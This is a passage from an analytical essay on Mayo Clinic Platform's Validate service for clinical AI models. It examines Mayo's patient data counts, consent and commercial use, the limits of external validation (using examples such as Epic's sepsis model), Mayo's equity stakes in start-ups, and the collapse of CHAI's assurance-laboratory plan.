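According to MedCity News, Mayo had about 10 million patients and Mercy about 15 million in 2022. Halamka said that they were "all different patients", which suggests a total of about 25 million. But Yu, Hu and colleagues (2025) counted 13.6 million patient records from Mayo and Mercy in *Launching Insights*, an earlier version of the 2026 paper, and Mayo's February 2026 announcement gave a combined total of 15.2 million patients.

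The most likely explanation is that Connect includes only some of Mercy's patients. *Mini-review of clinical data service platforms in the era of artificial intelligence* lists 10.4 million records for the Mayo Clinic Platform. If those records are all Mayo's and the number has not changed much, Mercy supplies fewer than 5 million, about a third of Mercy's patients. Mayo may also have changed how it counts. Between April 2025 and February 2026, the number of images rose from 3.9 billion to 12.6 billion, while the number of pathology reports fell from 12.9 million to 10.1 million.

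Larger figures measure other things. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mayo Clinic Platform doubles ecosystem size* reported that the platform "connects to" 56 million patient lives. That figure seems to include patients of the 61 healthcare providers that use the platform's technology, and a tester may not be able to reach their records. The American Hospital Association's *Mayo Clinic Unveils Global Data and Insights Platform to Support Health Systems* mentions 26 petabytes of clinical data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). This measures storage, and scans take up far more of it than diagnoses do, so a few patients with many scans could fill as much space as a great many patients with none.

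### Google, consent and commercial use

Mayo stores its own records in Google's cloud under a 10-year agreement from September 2019. The National Academy of Medicine compares this to renting a storage unit in a warehouse that Google owns, with Mayo holding the key. The agreement still drew criticism. The Wall Street Journal found that Google had access to more records than Mayo first disclosed (Evans, 2020, *Hospitals Give Tech Giants Access to Detailed Medical Records*). Mayo officials said that the deal allowed Mayo to share personal information but that it had no current plans to do so. Halamka replied, in Becker's Hospital Review's *How Mayo Clinic manages patient data privacy, consent in licensing deals*, that Mayo would never hand Google "the keys to the data" and would control any access. Patients were therefore relying partly on Mayo's policy, which Mayo could change, as well as on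 its access controls.

Re-identification is a worry even without Google. Healthcare Innovation reported that Mayo planned to use tokenization from 2026 to link a patient's de-identified records from different places. This could make tests more accurate, since a tester might find a cancer that another hospital had diagnosed. But a fuller record is easier to re-identify. Mayo points to its outside experts and its ban on re-identification. Those are real safeguards, though the ban works only if customers obey it or Mayo catches those who don't. Halamka no longer speaks of a perfect balance. With Cerrato and Krakowski, he conceded that "there is no perfect system" and called the federated approach the best option available.

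Even perfect de-identification would not satisfy a patient who objects to the use of their data. HIPAA does not require a patient's consent to use de-identified data, and Mayo had given such data to 16 digital companies within two years, according to the Lown Institute's *At Mayo Clinic, sharing patient data with companies fuels AI innovation*. Mayo responded to such concerns by re-examining its consent process, and in 2021 it also set up an advisory board of 11 patients, all from the Rochester area. The board can advise Mayo but cannot consent for other patients, including those in São Paulo.

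Asking individual patients for permission is at least partly feasible. *Case-control study on post-COVID-19 conditions*, which Mayo's ethics board reviewed, used de-identified records held by nference, a company that supplies research tools to Mayo's platform. The study excluded anyone without a research authorization on file. Mayo could apply the same rule to every commercial use of its data, and if it already does, it should say so prominently.

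Commercial use is central to the platform. Outside researchers pay for access by subscription, and *Mayo Clinic launches digital platform to speed up therapy development*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that a programme called Orchestrate offers de-identified data to drug and device companies. Halamka and Cerrato promise Connect's partners that their data "will not be sold". That may be true, since customers pay to use the records and never own them, but it will not reassure a patient who dislikes companies profiting from the records.

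A Validate test is probably the easiest of these uses to defend, because Mayo says the developer sees no records and receives only a report. A patient might reasonably accept that but object to a drug company's staff reading the same de-identified records.

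## Whether a Mayo report is enough: other hospitals, independence and published evidence

A hospital that buys a model because of a good Validate report is assuming that the model will do about as well on its own patients as it did on Mayo's. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, give three reasons to doubt this: patients differ between hospitals, hospitals measure things differently, and patient populations and measurements change over time.

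### Why a good score may not carry over

Patients with the same condition can differ greatly between hospitals. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the other centres. The models tested had AUCs of 0.90 to 0.95 at the cancer centres and 0.85 to 0.93 elsewhere. Van Calster and colleagues warn that a model built at a tertiary hospital, which takes difficult cases on referral, may estimate risks wrongly at a regional one. Mayo's main hospital in Rochester is a tertiary hospital, so a test there has the same limitation.

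A model's accuracy can also depend on a hospital's equipment and routines. One model for spotting hip fractures on X-rays had an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were alike in age, sex, weight and pain, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched patients on factors such as the scanner model and the urgency of the doctor's order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than chance, so the model had apparently learned more about how the hospitals worked than about fractures.

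A model's predictions can become less accurate over time without affecting its AUC. EuroSCORE predicts deaths after heart surgery, and researchers checked it against 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland. In 2001 it predicted a death rate of 5.6%, when the actual rate was 4.1%. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, and the actual rate was 2.8%. The AUC showed no steady decline over those years. Only a calibration check would have caught the problem, and Validate may not include one.

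Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) go further in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*. Pencina had co-written Halamka's 2022 proposal. They want each hospital to test a model on its own patients before using it, and to repeat the test regularly. The hospital would first run the model on past records, then in "silent mode", recording predictions for current patients and comparing them with what happened. It would use the silent-mode results to tune the model. They think local testing matters most for models whose inputs reflect how a hospital delivers care. They argue that if a model for predicting readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how that was possible.

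The same caution applies to bias results. In *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*, Kumar and Rose (2026) studied techniques meant to help under-represented groups. They trained models on records from Boston and Stanford to predict deaths among heart failure patients, then tested them on later Stanford patients. They found that the techniques' effect depended partly on how closely the test patients resembled those in the training data.

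### The Epic sepsis model

The health records company Epic released a model in 2018 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In later outside tests, its AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. One possible reason is that the model used antibiotics as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often suspect an infection already, so the model's predictions were partly based on what doctors knew.

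Epic responded to the criticism by promising to tune the model to each hospital's patients, which Youssef and colleagues take as tacit acceptance of their argument. Epic released a second version in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested that version on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, each of which had tuned it first. To compare the systems fairly, they set the cut-off at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

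| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at all four systems. Epic's own tests had given AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, so a hospital that trusted them would not have been badly misled about the AUC. But if Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

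Some of the differences came from hospital routine. The model is unreliable in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that window. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. Another hospital could not learn from a test on Mayo's records how often its own laboratory would be too slow for the model.

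A buyer cannot correct for such differences with a rule of thumb, because the sepsis model did worse at the two systems that were purely tertiary centres, while the ovarian models did better at specialist centres. Ning, Volovici and colleagues (2023), in *A roadmap to fair and trustworthy prediction model validation in healthcare*, describe a German score that predicts whether a patient's heart will restart after a cardiac arrest. In Germany, the heart restarted in 44% of cases. The score was poorly calibrated in some subgroups in two other European studies, where the rates were 44% and 50%, but well calibrated in a third, where the rate was 28%. Ning and colleagues conclude that a good result on a different population may be due to chance.

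### Hospitals that cannot test for themselves

Local testing costs money that many hospitals don't have. Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, said one of the country's best-resourced hospitals told him it was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt sepsis models without testing them themselves.

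Small hospitals also have too few patients to run their own tests. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that an external test needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome group. A hospital that finds five malignant pancreatic masses a year would need 20 years to reach 100. Without a Mayo report, such a hospital would realistically have to rely on the developer's own claims. *From bedside to bench* describes external validation as still relatively rare in this field, so even one outside test would put a model ahead of many of its competitors.

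More sites would help, up to a point. Van Calster and colleagues say that good, consistent results from tens of varied locations would be reassuring, though still no guarantee. The four sepsis results roughly show why the number matters. If those systems were a random sample, the 95% prediction interval for the AUC at a fifth system would run from about 0.71 to the maximum of 1. If 20 systems showed the same average and spread, the interval would narrow to about 0.77 to 0.97. It would not narrow much further, because the hospitals differ. Mayo can test on records from its own sites in Minnesota, Florida and Arizona, and its network is growing, but outside developers can still use data from far fewer than tens of partners.

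Halamka is closer to his critics than Mayo's marketing suggests. In January 2024, he and Cerrato warned in *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?* that algorithms approved by a national testing network would "likely fall short" if the network ignored local providers' needs and workflows. They also worried that leaving each provider to build its own laboratory would put smaller hospitals at a disadvantage.

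A sensible compromise is to use an outside report to narrow the choice of models, then run the chosen one silently for a few weeks. A short run would show how many alarms staff would face and whether the inputs were arriving properly, though it would not measure sensitivity for a rare cancer. Youssef and colleagues say that even a small amount of local data can help tune a model.

### Mayo's stakes in the companies it helps

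Mayo's "independent third-party source" is a third party when the model comes from an outside company, but its independence is more doubtful. Developers arrange tests through Mayo's sales team, so the company being tested is also the customer. Mayo also builds and licenses its own models, which could compete with some of those it tests.

Mayo also owns shares in some of the companies. Its start-up programme, Accelerate, gives companies access to de-identified data, advice from Mayo's experts, and help with validating their models and checking them for bias. Mayo Clinic announced in 2022 that, in return, the platform "will have an equity position in the companies". According to Fierce Healthcare's *Mayo Clinic launches AI startup program to help early-stage companies get market-ready*, the size of the stake would depend on a company's latest valuation, or Mayo would take a note or agreement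 that converts into shares later. Halamka leads the panel that reviews applications, according to Mayo Clinic Platform's *Helping innovative startups get market ready*.

So Mayo has held stakes in companies whose models it helped to test. It is unclear whether any of those companies received a Validate report, because the programme's public pages mention "proprietary tools and frameworks" for checking bias but don't name Validate. The programme's current terms are also unclear. Mayo Clinic did not mention equity when it announced 20 new start-ups in June 2026, but that September Pennic (2026) still referred to more than 130 "portfolio companies" in *Mayo Clinic Platform Accelerate Launches Multiyear Pathway for 12 Clinical AI Startups*.

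Mayo Clinic Platform advertises that companies have raised more than $500 million after the programme and that one graduate is valued at $3.5 billion. Mayo does not publish the size of its stakes, but even a 1% stake in that company would be worth $35 million.

Mayo's stake in the privacy software company TripleBlind is less of a worry, because it gives Mayo no obvious motive to inflate a model's score. Mayo and the investment firm General Catalyst led TripleBlind's 2021 funding round, and Halamka joined its board as an observer, according to MedCity News' *Mayo, General Catalyst lead $24M investment in data-sharing company*.

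This arrangement is defensible, within reason. Somebody has to pay for testing, and manufacturers in other industries routinely pay the laboratories that certify their products. Few organizations other than large health systems have both the records and the clinicians to do the work. Mayo's reputation is worth far more to it than a fee or a small stake, and a scandal over a rigged report would badly damage that reputation. An investor may even want to find a model's flaws before customers do.

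This defence works well against the suspicion that Mayo would falsify a result, but less well for the many judgement calls in a test, such as which patients to include, where to set the cut-off and how large a gap to call bias. A tester who wants a company to succeed could favour it in each of these decisions without noticing. Mayo could deal with much of the problem by stating on every report whether it holds a stake in the developer or has a competing product, and by letting someone else certify the result, as Halamka and his co-authors proposed in 2022.

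### The Coalition for Health AI and the assurance laboratories

The closest plan to that proposal came from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose leaders proposed a national network of "assurance laboratories" at the end of 2023. These organizations would test models for the whole industry. Mayo was a founding member of CHAI, and Halamka chaired its board when it relaunched as a nonprofit in March 2024. According to Halamka and Cerrato, the network would measure accuracy and bias, check subgroups, study usability, simulate the consequences of using a model in a given hospital, and monitor the model afterwards. They thought having large AI developers run the laboratories would be "not an ideal situation for ethical reasons".

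Critics said much the same about hospitals. Halamka expected major universities to host the laboratories, and universities build AI too. Julie Yoo, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, objected that several of the likely reviewers ran their own AI incubators, whose products could compete directly with those under review (Reader 2024, in Politico). Yoo's firm invests in start-ups, so it had its own interest, but her description fits Mayo and Accelerate well. Shamim Nemati, who studies medicine and AI at the University of California San Diego, would have preferred government-regulated trials at many sites.

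Anderson replied that start-ups could join the coalition, which already had about 1,800 members, and that small rural health systems could become laboratories too. He also argued that tests on past records would be cheaper than clinical trials. Halamka promised membership fees on a sliding scale. These are good answers to the complaint that the plan shut out small companies, but they don't address Yoo's objection, because a start-up that joins CHAI may still have a competitor judging its product. At a CHAI meeting that October, about 80 people from member organizations were still asking how the laboratories would disclose conflicts of interest and who would pay for the tests.

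Politicians took up the objection. In May 2024, the Republican congresswoman Mariannette Miller-Meeks saw "clear signs of attempt at regulatory capture", meaning companies were trying to control the rules meant to restrain them, Gizmodo reported. In October 2025, the deputy health secretary, Jim O'Neill, and the FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, suggested in the Washington Examiner's *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again* that large hospital systems and older technology companies had funded CHAI "perhaps looking to undercut their new competitors". O'Neill also called CHAI a potential "cartel", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation*.

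By then CHAI had dropped the plan. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that it collapsed around the start of 2025, and he now considers the plan a mistake. He had assumed that hospitals would most want help before buying a model, but they turned out to want help monitoring models already in use. That fits Youssef and colleagues' argument, and it is awkward for Validate, which helps hospitals decide what to buy.

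Part of the idea survived in a partnership CHAI announced in May 2025, in which a company called BeeKeeper AI would test heart failure models on data from Mount Sinai's and Morehouse's medical schools. CHAI otherwise turned to recommending companies that help hospitals oversee their models, and in February 2026 it told those companies to stop describing themselves as certified by CHAI. On 2 December 2026, Anderson discussed state "sandboxes", in which states let companies try out healthcare AI. Hughes (2026) reports in *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* that Anderson considers proving that the products work to be the industry's biggest obstacle.

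### The published record

Mayo could supply some of that proof by publishing Validate reports. Apart from a sample report, no full report on any named product seems to be public, only headline scores such as Echo IQ's.

The most relevant research paper from Mayo does not fill the gap. In April 2025, Yu and colleagues, including Halamka, described four projects that used the platform's records:

- imitating clinical trials of heart failure drugs with data from past patients
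- checking whether blood pressure drugs were linked to a lower risk of dementia in people with mild cognitive impairment
- predicting which people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's disease, up to five years ahead
- predicting serious heart problems after a liver transplant

The last two involved building or testing models, but the paper gives no AUC, sensitivity or other performance figure for either. It reports that the transplant model outperformed the team's earlier ones, but not by how much. It lists a "potential research paper" among the outcomes of each project. The researchers worked in Discover, the platform's research environment, and do not mention Validate. The paper adequately shows that researchers can do useful work on the platform, but readers cannot check its claim that the results underscore the platform's role in validating models "across diverse healthcare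 settings".

By comparison, Carter, Johnson and Strom (2026), in *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm*, tested software that detects a weakly pumping heart from an ECG. Four American sites supplied 16,000 patients' records, of which 13,960 were usable. The AUC was 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 0.93), sensitivity was 84.5% (82.2 to 86.6%) and specificity was 83.6% (82.9 to 84.2%). The paper reports that 7.9% of the patients had the condition, so the software caught about 930 of some 1,100 cases and raised about 2,100 false alarms. These counts are consistent with the paper's reported positive predictive value of about 30%.

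A hospital can then adapt the figures to its own patients. If 2% of them had a weak heart pump, and the sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the positive predictive value would drop to about 10%. But every patient in the study had an echocardiogram within 30 days of the ECG, so a doctor had usually seen some reason to check the heart. The software might do worse on people with no such reason. Even if the figures are good, a buyer should also ask who built the software and who paid for the study.

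Mayo can reasonably keep reports private, because developers might refuse to have their models tested if they had to publish bad results, and a hospital can ask to see the full report before it signs a contract. But if developers publicize only good scores, the tested models will look better as a group than they are. Wong and colleagues published their low positive predictive values alongside the better results, so hospitals considering Epic's model can plan for the false alarms.

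Because the reports are private, outsiders also cannot judge Validate itself. The most useful study would compare models' Validate scores with their later performance at the hospitals that bought them. If the two were close, a small hospital could rely on a Mayo report with some confidence. Mayo does not appear to have published such a comparison.

Outsiders can at least check Mayo's claim that Validate is the "first and only product in the industry" to report on a model's bias, sensitivity and specificity. Mayo may well have been first, but "only" is hard to defend, because Dandelion Health and later BeeKeeper AI offered much the same kind of test. *Dandelion Health launches pilot to evaluate AI performance and potential bias*, in Healthcare IT News, reports that Dandelion began testing ECG models from developers anywhere in the world in 2023, less than a year after Validate's launch, though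 its pilot was narrower than Validate.
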